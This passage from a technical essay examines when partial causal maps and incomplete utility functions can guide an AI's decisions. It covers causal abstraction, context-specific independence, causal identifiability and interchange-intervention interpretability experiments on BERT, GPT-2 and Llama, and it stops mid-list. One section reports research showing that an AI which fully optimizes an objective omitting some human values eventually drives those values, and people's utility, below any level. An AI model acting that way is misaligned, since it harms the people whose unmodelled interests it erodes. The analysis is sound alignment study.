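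That proviso matters a great deal if an AI acts on the model. The approval rate of 0.74 is the result when the customer gets a cheap plan and company 1 keeps choosing between the two cheap plans as before. No single plan in the example has that rate. An agent that chooses the plan itself can produce a rate of 0.9 or 0.1, and the map labels both plans "cheap". Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other weightings may suit other purposes.

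The right weights can also be hard to find. In another version of the example, the data record each customer's hospital but not the insurance company, which influences both the hospital and the plan. With customers split evenly, weights that ignore this hidden cause give 0.5 for both hospitals instead of 0.74 and 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim therefore let the weights depend on hidden causes that the merged variable shares with others, but these extra dependencies can make it impossible to work out some causal effects from the available data.

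### The image experiments

Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra arrow on images of handwritten digits. Odd digits were red 90% of the time, and even digits were blue 90% of the time. Blue digits were light 70% of the time, and red digits were dark 70% of the time. Each image had a colour label that was wrong 10% of the time. The map kept only whether an image was light or dark. The task was to estimate how often the label would be "red" for the digit 0 if someone made the image light.

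These probabilities imply an answer of about 0.14. A diagram without an arrow from digit to label requires the same answer for every digit, and the best such answer is about 0.34. Over 10 trials, the network with the extra arrow became more accurate with more data, but the network without it did not learn the right answer. A third network, which used the full images, also improved but had larger errors than the one with the extra arrow because it had far more detail to model.

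A second experiment generated images. Each digit had its own colour 90% of the time, with 0s usually red and 5s usually cyan. The networks had to produce three kinds of image: typical 0s (mostly red), 0s that result from setting the digit (all colours), and 0s that result from changing a 5 into a 0 (mostly cyan). A network without causal structure managed only the typical 0s. An earlier method of theirs managed all three reasonably well with a summary of 16 numbers per image, but failed when the summary was a single bit. The projected method succeeded with one bit. When they varied the summary from 1 to 256 bits, the earlier method's images improved gradually and the projected method's looked equally good at every size. (They judged these results by looking at sample images, so there are no error rates to compare.)

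The projected method works with so little information because it fills in the missing details at random, with the right probabilities. If an image takes 100 bits to describe and the summary keeps 10, the method samples the other 90. This produces a realistic 0 but does not recover the particular 0 that the summary came from. Similarly, a map that loses information may predict how many patients are in pain but not which ones.

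### When part of a utility function can be transferred

Suppose a person's utility depends on X, which the map covers, and on Y, which it does not. The easiest case is an additive one, *U* = *f*(X) + *g*(Y). For two options *a* and *b*, the difference in expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_a]-\mathbb{E}[U_b]=\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X_a)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X_b)]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[g(Y_a)]-\mathbb{E}[g(Y_b)]\big)$$

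An AI whose model covers only X can compute the first bracket. Ranking the options by *f* is guaranteed to be right only if the options have the same expected *g*(Y), which makes the second bracket zero, or if the difference in *f* is larger than the whole range of *g*, so that the second bracket cannot outweigh it.

For example, let *f* be the number of years a treatment adds to a patient's life, and let *g* be −5 if the patient is in constant pain and 0 otherwise. The map covers years but not pain. Treatment A adds 10 years and treatment B adds 8. If both are equally likely to cause pain, A is better by 2. If A always causes pain and B never does, A is worth 5 and B is worth 8. A third treatment that adds 3 years is worse than A whether or not either causes pain, because the gap of 7 is larger than *g*'s range of 5.

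Whether two options have the same expected *g*(Y) is a causal question, and past records may not be enough to answer it. Suppose the patients in the records who lived longer were in less pain because they had been healthier to begin with. A drug that extends life might still not reduce pain.

A more general form is *U* = *g*(Y) + *h*(Y)*f*(X), where *h*(Y) is always positive. Here *f* ranks the options correctly if Y stays fixed, even when the outcome for X is uncertain, but it can rank them wrongly if Y differs between them. For example, with *g* = 0, an option with *f* = 3 and *h* = 1 is worth 3, while one with *f* = 2 and *h* = 2 is worth 4, even though *f* ranks the first option higher.

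Even when more X is always better, how a person ranks gambles over X can depend on the condition. Suppose that utility is X in one condition and X² in another. In both, a person prefers 4 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 0. In the first condition, a coin toss between 4 and 0 has an expected utility of 2, so the person prefers a sure 2.5, which has a utility of 2.5. In the second, the coin toss has an expected utility of 8, so the person prefers it to a sure 2.5, which has a utility of 6.25.

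The problem is worse when Y can reverse the effect of X. Let X be the hours a relative spends visiting a patient, let Y be 1 if the patient welcomes the visits and −1 if the patient dreads them, and let *U* = XY. Three hours are better than one if the visits are welcome (*U* is 3 rather than 1) and worse if the patient dreads them (*U* is −3 rather than −1). *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls a priority inseparable when the preferred value of one feature reverses as other features change, and argues that realistic priorities can be inseparable to the greatest possible degree.

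Averaging over Y hides the problem. If 90% of patients welcome visits, every extra hour makes things worse for the other 10%, yet the average of Y is 0.8 and expected utility is 0.8X, so longer visits seem better for everyone. Like the approval rate of 0.74, the average describes a mixture and can't guide a decision about one known patient.

### Fixed comparisons and bounds

A partial map can support comparisons in which the unmapped variables stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. If the objective is the person's true utility with every omitted attribute fixed at its present value, and the robot does not change those attributes, then any gain on the objective is an equal gain in utility.

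This is hard because the robot has to avoid changing things that its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the set of such things is presumably large and unknown. If a human variable has no counterpart in the AI's model, the AI cannot check whether that variable has changed, so its best option may be to change as little as possible overall.

Holding Y fixed also doesn't help if nobody knows what Y is. In the visiting example, an AI can leave the patient's feelings about the relative unchanged and still not know whether to arrange more visits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this difficulty by assuming more of every attribute is always better, which rules out cases like *U* = XY.

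A partial map can also help bound utility. In the additive case, utility lies between *f*(X) plus the lowest value of *g* and *f*(X) plus the highest. Treatment A is worth between 5 and 10, and treatment B between 3 and 8. Because these ranges overlap, they do not show which treatment is better. In the visiting example, one hour is worth either −1 or 1, and three hours are worth either −3 or 3. More visiting improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount, so an AI that reads only X has no reason to prefer it. The map does not contain the limits on *g* and Y, so they have to come from knowledge of the person's values.

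### Are the important variables the easiest to map?

The missing variables may usually be minor. People have words for the things that matter most to them and write about them constantly, so an AI trained on human text should learn those things first. If Wentworth is right that concepts like "tree" correspond to patterns any good predictor would find, many important variables should be easy to locate.

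There are plausible counterexamples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Medicine had a similar problem, since anyone can feel a pulse but assessing brain function takes training or instruments. (Having a concept is also different from being able to measure it. An AI may understand the word "well-being" perfectly and still be unable to tell how a particular community is doing.)

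The recommendation example shows that the reply offers limited protection even where it is true. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The objective includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, that revenue and quality start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7. The system raises revenue and quality equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally.

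Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure an attribute's current importance by its sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it. In this example, an attribute with value *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*).

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Utility | Sensitivity of revenue and quality | Sensitivity of diversity and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
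| 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 0.07 | unbounded |

At the start, the two attributes in the objective matter most, as the reply supposes, and utility rises from 16 to 20 as the system improves them. After that, the attributes the system has been using up matter more, and utility falls below 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove general results that follow the same pattern. A good choice of attributes guarantees an improvement only near the starting state, and only if the objective contains the attributes that are currently most sensitive and the robot doesn't waste resources. They also prove that, whichever attributes the objective includes, fully optimizing it eventually takes utility below any chosen level if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state and an attribute the objective omits can fall low enough.

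They propose updating the objective regularly so that it always contains the currently most sensitive attributes. In the example, this means adding diversity and well-being once they become scarce, which requires a map for them. Without one, the designers can only stop the system near the point where all four attributes equal 5, and they need a way to measure diversity and well-being to know when that is.

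Mapping every variable would still not be enough if the AI weighted them wrongly relative to one another. If the system in the example counted all four attributes but gave revenue ten times its proper weight, it would end with a utility of about 12.8, which is worse than if it left out diversity and well-being. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of failure when the possible states are bounded. If people value a state at or below some catastrophic level, and no attribute in that state can improve without another getting worse, then there is an objective that rewards every attribute people care about and still leads to that state. The theorem does not show how likely anyone is to choose such an objective.

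## Independence that holds only in some contexts

In the patient example, a map that predicts recovery can leave out the ventilator because the ventilator never makes a difference. More often, a variable is irrelevant only in some contexts. Poole and Zhang (2003), in *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of a house with air conditioning. The indoor temperature depends on the weather only while the air conditioning is off, and on the thermostat only while it is on, so a model that leaves out the weather works only while the air conditioning is on.

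### Context-specific independence

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave this idea its standard definition. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run into each variable from its parents. Each variable also has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Two variables X and Y are contextually independent given Z and the context C = c if

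$$\Pr(x\mid y,z,c)=\Pr(x\mid z,c)$$

for all values x, y and z, leaving out combinations of y, z and c that have zero probability. In other words, someone who knows Z, and knows that C equals c, learns nothing more about X from Y. Ordinary conditional independence requires the same equation for every value of C, whereas context-specific independence requires it for one value only.

In their main example, a variable has three yes/no parents, so its probability table would ordinarily need eight distributions, one for each combination of parent values. But whenever one of the parents, U, is true, the other two make no difference. One distribution then covers all the cases where U is true, and four cover the cases where it is false, so five are enough. The saving is larger if a variable has five yes/no parents and one of them determines which two of the other four matter. That variable needs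 eight distributions instead of 32.

### Idle arrows and labelled graphs

An arrow is idle in a context if the parent makes no difference to the child in that context once the other parents' values are given. Boutilier and colleagues call such arrows vacuous. One way to find idle arrows is to store each table as a tree of tests on the parents' values. In the example above, the tree first tests whether U is true, and it tests the other two parents only if U is false. If no path that fits the context tests a parent, the arrow from that parent is idle.

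To test whether two variables are independent in a context, one deletes every idle arrow and then applies the usual graphical test, d-separation, which checks whether the known variables block every route along which information could pass. For example, when the ventilator is on (V = 1), the heartbeat H equals 1 whatever the brain does, so the arrow from brain function B to H is idle. The only remaining route between B and H runs through their common effect P (recovery possible), and an unobserved common effect passes no information. The heartbeat therefore gives no information about brain function in ventilated patients.

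Boutilier and colleagues prove that every independence this procedure finds is genuine, but it can miss some because a tree has to test variables in some order. For example, recovery requires both brain function and a heartbeat, so a tree for P might test B first and then, if B = 1, test H. When H = 0, the arrow from B to P is idle, but the tree still tests B, so the procedure misses the independence.

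The test on the reduced graph can also miss facts that appear only when each case is checked separately. *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* (Mokhtarian, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which X could affect Y only through the chain X → Z → W → Y. The arrow from Z to W is inactive when T = 0, and the arrow from W to Y is inactive when T = 1. X therefore never affects Y, even though every arrow is active in some context.

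In *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013) label an arrow with the settings of the child's other parents for which the parent at the arrow's tail makes no difference to the child. In their example, taken from earlier work, a guard watches workers, visitors and spies approach a building. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, but among workers, women wear them more often than men. The arrow from gender to badge is therefore labelled "spy, visitor". The labelling reduces the number of free probabilities in the model from 11 to 9.

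The patient model has four labelled arrows:

| Arrow | Idle when | Why |
|---|---|---|
| B to H | V = 1 | the ventilator keeps the heart beating anyway |
| V to H | B = 1 | the heart beats anyway |
| B to P | H = 0 | recovery is impossible anyway |
| H to P | B = 0 | recovery is impossible anyway |

*Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2019) treats interventions as contexts too. It gives each variable an extra parent that works as a switch. When the switch is on, the variable's other parents have no effect on it. The intervention do(H = 0) is then a context in which neither the brain nor the ventilator affects the heartbeat.

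### From idle arrows to a local map

Suppose a map keeps some of the AI's variables and drops the rest. The case for using it in a context C = c runs as follows:

1. In this context, every arrow from a dropped variable (other than C itself) to a kept one is idle.
2. The arrows are idle because of the equations, not just in the available data, so they stay idle when someone intervenes within the context.
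3. Two states in this context that differ only in dropped variables therefore have the same effects on the kept ones.
4. A map may merge states that have the same effects at the human level, which is the abstract invariance condition.
5. The actions under consideration leave C at c.
6. The human's model is right about how the kept variables affect one another in this context.
7. So the map is valid for those actions in this context.

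In a context where one of the arrows is active, two states that differ only in a dropped variable can affect a kept variable differently, so merging them fails there. The map therefore holds only in contexts where these arrows are inactive.

Boutilier and colleagues define an idle arrow, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives the condition for merging states. Neither work states the requirements about interventions, actions and the human's model as conditions on a local map, and neither draws the conclusion. The requirement about the human's model is easy to overlook. Abstract invariance ensures that some coarse model fits the merged states, but not that the person has that model.

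The closest precedent is the robot planning method in *CAMPs* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020). The robot restricts its own behaviour to a context and drops every variable that cannot affect its reward there. For example, a household robot can ignore the weather as long as it stays indoors. If a step would violate the context, the abstract model sends the robot to a sink state, which it can never leave and which has a reward of minus infinity. The planner therefore avoids leaving the region where the simplification is justified. The penalty does not measure how good or bad the outdoors is, which the abstract model does not describe.

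### Why heartbeat stands for life only without a ventilator

Map 1 classifies a patient as alive (L) based on heartbeat (H) and drops B and V. The argument applies to this map in one context, where somebody holds the heart stopped. This intervention makes both arrows into H idle, and because H = 0, the arrow from B to P is idle too. Map 1 can then merge patients with and without brain function, because none of them can recover. Four of the nine pairs of background setting and intervention on which map 1 passes come from this context.

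With the ventilator on and no intervention, the arrow from B to H has no effect, but the arrow from B to P still does. Two ventilated patients can have the same heartbeat although only one has brain function and can recover. Map 1 counts both as alive and is wrong about one of them. An arrow's lack of effect does not help this map if the map needs the information that arrow carried.

With the ventilator off, the equation H = B or V becomes H = B. The arrow from B to P is still active whenever the heart beats, so the argument does not apply. Map 1 works here because no two states have the same value of H but different values of B. P is contextually independent of B given H when V = 0, but only because the formal definition leaves out combinations with zero probability. Restarting the heart of a patient without brain function produces one of those combinations, and map 1 then fails.

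### Disabled mechanisms and missing states

*Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of context-specific independence. Either the context disables a mechanism, or the mechanism is intact but the states that would reveal it never occur in that context. Data from the context alone can look the same in both cases.

*Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) illustrates missing states with a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. If winter temperatures never rise above 0°C, the quantity is independent of temperature in the winter data, although the mechanism is the same all year. Heating the site above 0°C in January would therefore change the quantity.

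Rabel and colleagues therefore draw two graphs for each context. The descriptive graph omits an arrow if the cause makes no difference to the effect across the states observed in that context, so the descriptive graph for winter has no arrow from temperature. The physical graph keeps the arrow if, under that context's equations, the cause makes a difference across the states observed in all contexts combined. A map must use the physical graph to predict the results of interventions, but even that graph can omit an arrow that matters only in states nobody has observed.

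Data from several contexts can sometimes reveal which source is responsible for the independence. Rabel and colleagues point out that a context variable can change a mechanism only if it directly causes the variable that the mechanism sets. The ventilator is not a direct cause of P. So if, among patients with a heartbeat, brain function makes a difference to recovery only for those on ventilators, the mechanism has not changed and the unventilated data must lack the relevant states. Nobody could make this comparison before ventilators existed, because there were no records of ventilated patients.

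Even a genuine context-specific independence may not determine the direction of a causal arrow. Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, use one graph per context to represent a system and show that different collections of graphs can imply the same independencies. Data from interventions can rule out some of these collections.

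### Contexts that the system or the agent can change

A context variable may be an effect of the system it describes. In an example from Günther and colleagues, latent heat affects soil moisture differently in dry and wet soil, but rain can make dry soil wet. Looking only at data from dry soil then creates a false association between rain and latent heat, because both influence whether the soil is dry.

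The same error is easy to make with patient data. Suppose that brain function and ventilation are independent, that each is present in half of all patients, and that a heartbeat requires at least one of them. If a study includes only patients with a heartbeat, everyone off the ventilator has brain function, but only half of those on it do. Ventilators would appear to destroy brain function, although ventilation has no effect on it in the model.

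The more serious problem for an agent that acts is that its own plan can change the context, for example by switching on a ventilator. A sink state like the one Chitnis and colleagues use prevents this only if the model predicts that the action leaves the context.

### Near-independence

An arrow may have a small effect in a context rather than none. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating nearly equal entries in a table as equal, which makes the model smaller but less accurate. Merging states with nearly equal entries gives an approximate map. If the chance of recovery is 0.30 in one state and 0.32 in another, a map that uses 0.31 for both is off by 0.01 in each.

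Small effects can add up when a map drops many variables. If each of 20 dropped variables can shift the chance of recovery by 0.02, together they may shift it by as much as 0.4. It can also be hard to tell a weak arrow from one that has no effect. Chitnis and colleagues find independencies by sampling values of one variable and checking whether the distribution of another changes, so they can miss a dependence that appears only at rare values. They choose among contexts by performance on training tasks, so they will catch the mistake only if those tasks include the rare values.

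### Working out causal effects from passive records

A local map has to predict the effects of interventions, but the available data are often only observational. A causal effect is identifiable if the observational data and the causal graph determine it uniquely. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, is enough to derive every effect that is identifiable in this sense. Tikka and colleagues show that more effects can become identifiable if we also know which arrows have no effect in which contexts.

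In their first example, a hidden variable L may influence both a treatment X and an outcome Y, which normally makes it impossible to separate the effect of X from that of L. But when an observed variable A equals 0, L does not affect X, and when A = 1, X does not affect Y. The effect is then

$$\Pr(Y\mid do(X))=\Pr(Y\mid X,A{=}0)\Pr(A{=}0)+\Pr(Y\mid A{=}1)\Pr(A{=}1)$$

Suppose X is a drug, Y is recovery and L is the severity of the illness. For half of the patients (A = 0), a lottery decides who gets the drug, and 80% recover with it and 50% without it. The other half (A = 1) carry resistant bacteria, so the drug does nothing for them. Doctors give it to the sicker half of this group, and 20% of them recover. Of the rest, 60% recover, so the rate for the whole group is 40%. Under the formula, 60% of all patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 45% if nobody did. The standard adjustment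 compares treated and untreated patients within each group and then averages across the groups. It gives 50% with the drug and 55% without it, which makes a helpful drug look harmful.

Tikka and colleagues prove that deciding whether an effect is non-identifiable is NP-hard in this setting, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist. They give a set of rules that includes do-calculus as a special case and never produces a wrong formula, and a program that searches for derivations. They do not prove that the rules find every identifiable effect.

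Tikka and colleagues prove that an effect may be identifiable in every context's reduced graph and still not be identifiable overall, so checking the graphs separately can mislead. Mokhtarian and colleagues consider a stricter setting, in which the context variables are observed, have no causes in the graph, and are not among the treatments or outcomes. They prove that an effect is then identifiable if and only if it is identifiable in each context's reduced graph.

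In one direction, the proof simply recombines the contexts:

$$\Pr(y\mid do(x))=\sum_c \Pr(y\mid do(x),c)\,\Pr(c)$$

The weights Pr(c) come directly from passive data because the action cannot change the context. If it could, the weights would be Pr(c | do(x)), which is another causal effect to identify. For the other direction, if the effect is not identifiable in one context, Mokhtarian and colleagues construct two models in which that context is almost certain. The models produce almost identical passive data but clearly different effects, so no continuous formula can recover the effect from the data.

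These theorems do not apply to map 1. They assume that every combination of observed values has positive probability, but without ventilators or interventions, heartbeat and brain function are always present or absent together.

Chen and Darwiche (2025), in *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, make the same positivity assumption but consider individual values instead of whole variables. Suppose a company ignores degrees when it sets salaries for entry-level jobs. It may then be possible to calculate from records how many people would hold a low-paid entry-level job if everyone had at least ten years' experience, but not how many would hold a low-paid senior job.

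They also find that the list of possible contexts can matter. In their example about flight delays, the country of departure is hidden. It does not affect the treatment on short flights or the delay on long ones. The treatment's effect on delays is identifiable if every flight is either short or long, but no part of it is identifiable if that list might be incomplete, even though the facts about short and long flights are the same. In the patient example, a list containing only "ventilator on" and "ventilator off" has a similar weakness, since it leaves out any other machine that could keep blood moving.

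## Describing one network with several local models

The contexts in the previous section were named variables, such as whether a ventilator is running. A neural network doesn't come with such labels. It may compute a quantity in the human model one way for some inputs and another way for others. No single map then holds for all inputs, and researchers have to find out by experiment which inputs share a map.

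### Swapping part of one computation into another

The main tool is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations that they think carry some human-level variable. They then run the network on a second input, called the base, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded values, and let the network finish.

In an example adapted from Pîslar and colleagues, a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. The hypothesis is that it first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. For the base 4 + 2 + 8, P is 6 and the answer is 14. For the source 3 + 9 + 7, P is 12 and the answer is 19. If the recorded part carries P, swapping its source value into the base run should give 12 + 8 = 20. An output of 14 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 19 would suggest that the part carries the whole total.

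Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the human-level model's prediction. It applies the consistency test for abstraction maps to one kind of intervention, compares only outputs, and averages the results instead of requiring every case to pass.

Researchers usually swap a set of directions in the space of activations rather than individual neurons. Distributed alignment search learns these directions by rotating the activations and adjusting the rotation until swapping a chosen number of directions gives the predicted outputs as often as possible. The network stays fixed during this training.

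Researchers know what each swapped value should mean because it comes from a known input. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a swap can set only values that some actual input produces. In the earlier example of a network that picks the larger of two numbers, no input makes both differences positive, so no single swap can test what happens when both are. High accuracy therefore provides no evidence about activations that ordinary inputs never cause.

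### Sets of inputs on which every swap succeeds

An accuracy of 70% could mean that a hypothesis is right for 70% of inputs, or that it is slightly wrong everywhere. Early work avoided this ambiguity by looking for a set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Geiger, Richardson and Potts did this in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), using BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

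The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "These are dogs" follows from "these are pugs", but negation reverses the direction, so "these are not pugs" follows from "these are not dogs". The human-level model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words, and reverses it if the sentence contains a negation. The researchers tested a sample of swaps at 36 locations in the network, chose the most promising location, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples.

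The results form a graph with a node for each example and a line between two examples if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. A set in which every swap succeeds is a clique, meaning every node has a line to every other. Finding the largest clique is generally infeasible in a big graph, so the researchers used a greedy search, which found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

Chance doesn't explain these sets. If swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10<sup>−8</sup>. The largest set used only 13 of the 69 more specific words (such as "pug") in the data, so it covered a coherent region of meaning. But that region was small, with less than 4% of the roughly 2,650 examples implied by the seven million pairs.

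The small size may partly reflect the strictness of the test. A set of 98 examples contains 4,753 pairs, and a single failed swap disqualifies the whole set. If 1% of pairs failed at random, about 48 would fail, and the search would have to discard examples until no failing pairs remained. Geiger, Richardson and Potts also point out that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and that their greedy search could have missed larger sets.

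### Combining models over a partition of the inputs

Pîslar and colleagues relaxed the test in two ways. They allowed some swaps to fail, and they let different causal models describe different inputs. Their combined model starts from several causal models with the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. It divides the inputs into non-overlapping parts, Δ<sub>1</sub> to Δ<sub>k</sub>, one for each model. If *P* is an intermediate variable of model *j*, its equation in the combined model is

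$$f^{*}_P(v)=\begin{cases} f^{\,j}_P(v) & \text{if the input lies in } \Delta_j\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *v* is a setting of all the variables, *f<sup>j</sup><sub>P</sub>* is the equation for variable *P* in model *j*, and ∅ is a null value that switches *P* off. For example, a network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and compute the total directly when X is larger. For 2 + 5 + 4, the combined model computes X + Y = 7 and then 7 + 4 = 11. For 5 + 5 + 4, it computes Y + Z = 9 and then 5 + 9 = 14.

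Inputs that no informative model describes well go to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the answer itself. That model is perfectly accurate and explains nothing. The coverage of a combined model is the share of inputs that the trivial model does not have to handle:

$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

To choose the parts, Pîslar and colleagues build one graph for each informative model. A line between two inputs has weight 1 if the swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The accuracy of a set of inputs is the average weight over all its pairs. Given a minimum accuracy λ, the algorithm works as follows:

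1. For each model, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in that model's graph.
2. Add inputs in that order as long as the average weight of the set stays at or above λ.
3. Give the largest resulting set to its model and remove those inputs.
4. Repeat until every input has a model or no model can take any of those left, and assign the remainder to the trivial model.

In an example with eight inputs and λ = 0.4, the first model takes five inputs with an accuracy of 0.45. The second model has no successful swaps among the other three inputs, so those go to the trivial model and coverage is about 62%.

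Lowering λ raises coverage, but λ limits only the average, so the added inputs may include some that the model describes badly, like the two ventilated patients in the ward of 1,000. λ must equal 1 for coverage to mean that every tested swap within each part succeeded.

### Results on sums and Boolean expressions

Pîslar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training a separate copy to solve each of two tasks perfectly. The first task was to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Each candidate model had either one of the three numbers or the sum of two of them as its intermediate variable.

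Up to layer 4, swaps could isolate each of the three numbers, so the network had not started adding them. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between those layers, every informative model was partly accurate. X + Y did better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use X, but not Z, while it processes Y. At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single models at accuracies of 0.9 to 1, and the best combination used all the candidates. At an accuracy of 0.8, the difference disappeared.

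The second task was to evaluate expressions of the form N<sub>1</sub>(N<sub>2</sub>(X) B N<sub>3</sub>(Y)). X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each N is either "not" or nothing, which gives 64 inputs. One can work from the inside outwards, or first apply De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y". Each candidate model had one intermediate variable from one of these methods.

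At layer 10 and perfect accuracy, no single model covered more than half of the inputs. Combining N<sub>2</sub>(X) with either X or N<sub>2</sub> covered 75%, and combining N<sub>2</sub> with N<sub>1</sub>(N<sub>2</sub>(X)) covered 88%. At 0.8 accuracy, every model covered all the inputs by itself.

The algorithm guarantees that combinations never do worse than the best single model, so it is not surprising that they did better. The first step assigns that model everything it can cover, and later steps only add to this. The results are informative only if the gain is larger than a search with this much freedom would produce anyway.

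### Swaps that predict no change

The Boolean task allows a simple check on the size of the gain. Even if a map is useless and its swaps never affect the network, a swap still counts as a success whenever the human-level model predicts that the answer will stay the same.

Take the model with N<sub>2</sub> as its variable. In the 32 inputs where N<sub>2</sub> is nothing, every swap replaces "nothing" with "nothing", so the useless map is perfectly accurate there. Among the other 32 inputs, N<sub>2</sub>(X) is true in 16, and a second useless map for that variable is perfectly accurate on those. The same counts apply to the other two combinations. The maps that Pîslar and colleagues trained compare as follows:

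| | Useless maps | Trained maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one model on all 64 inputs | about 75% | at least 80% |
| Coverage of one model at perfect accuracy | 50% | 50% or less |
| Coverage of two models at perfect accuracy | 75% | 75% or 88%, depending on the pair |

So the trained maps do carry some information, since their accuracy on the full set is higher and no pair of useless maps for these variables could reach 88%. But 75% coverage is no evidence that the network works the way the combined model describes. The sums are a better test, because there a useless map is perfectly accurate on at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs, which must all share the same value of the variable. Pîslar and colleagues compare combinations with single models but not with a baseline of useless maps.

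BERT's small sets pass this check, since Geiger, Richardson and Potts report that each contained many swaps that changed the network's answer. A recent experiment on a larger model is harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that carries a city's spoken language. Only 14.3% of held-out swaps succeeded. The method then sorted the cities into an English group and a Spanish group, each with about 98% accuracy, and a remainder with very low accuracy. Swaps between languages mostly failed.

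Li and colleagues conclude that the map separates a few large language groups but does not represent language in general. The 98% may not support even that conclusion. When two English-speaking cities are swapped, the predicted answer is "English" both before and after, so a map that did nothing would also pass such a swap.

Choosing how to divide the inputs into parts adds to the freedom of choosing a map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Pîslar and colleagues allow only linear maps, so this result does not apply directly to their method. But a partition can be too flexible even with simple maps. If each part contains only one input, there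 are no pairs left to swap, and any hypothesis fits perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues prevent this by allowing only as many parts as there are candidate models.

### From a list of inputs to a rule

For sums and Boolean expressions, the researchers tested every possible input, so a list of which inputs belong to which part is enough. A network that reads ordinary text will mostly receive inputs that are not on any list, so using a local map for it requires a rule for deciding whether the map applies to a new input.

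Li and colleagues add this step. They keep only inputs the network answers correctly, and search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs pass in both directions. They then train a classifier to predict the group of an unseen input. One of their tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The prompts list ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then ask who filled one of the containers. They hypothesized that the network finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement in the list.

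Only 24% of pairs passed overall. The group that passed consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. When a classifier used only the position to select new prompts, swaps among the prompts it accepted succeeded 90% of the time. With a classifier that used features extracted from the network's activations, 98% succeeded. The accepted prompts ask about several positions, so the map predicts that most of these swaps will change the answer, and a useless map would fail.

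This is much stronger support than a partition alone, but it covers only new prompts of the same kind as the old ones. A random sample of such prompts will also usually miss rare failures.

A partition can also show that the human-level model lacks a variable. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on expressions of the form "(a and b) or c" and began with a human-level model whose only variable was the final answer. One location in the network gave an accuracy of about 78%. Among the inputs that passed there, "a and b" was always false, so the answer was simply c. This suggested adding "a and b" to the model as a variable. A second round at an earlier location separated a from b. The network therefore computed the formula as written, not the equivalent "(a or c) and (b or c)".

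Here a single, more detailed model replaced the partition. That is better than a list of exceptions, but Li and colleagues caution that it may not work for hypotheses with many interacting variables, where errors can accumulate and large consistent groups may be hard to find.

### Several mechanisms at work on the same input

A partition assigns each input to exactly one model. If the base and the source of a swap lie in different parts, the source has only a null value for the variable that the base needs, so the combined model makes no prediction and the algorithm leaves the swap out of the score. The models therefore never have to agree with one another, whereas maps with overlapping validity regions can be checked against each other where they overlap.

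Assigning one model to each input can also misdescribe the network. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied the same kind of retrieval as in the Gemma experiment, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three mechanisms, which one swap can tell apart. The base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the source, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The swap can then have three effects:

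- The positional mechanism looks up the second statement in the base and gives "jam".
- The lexical mechanism looks up Ann and gives "ale".
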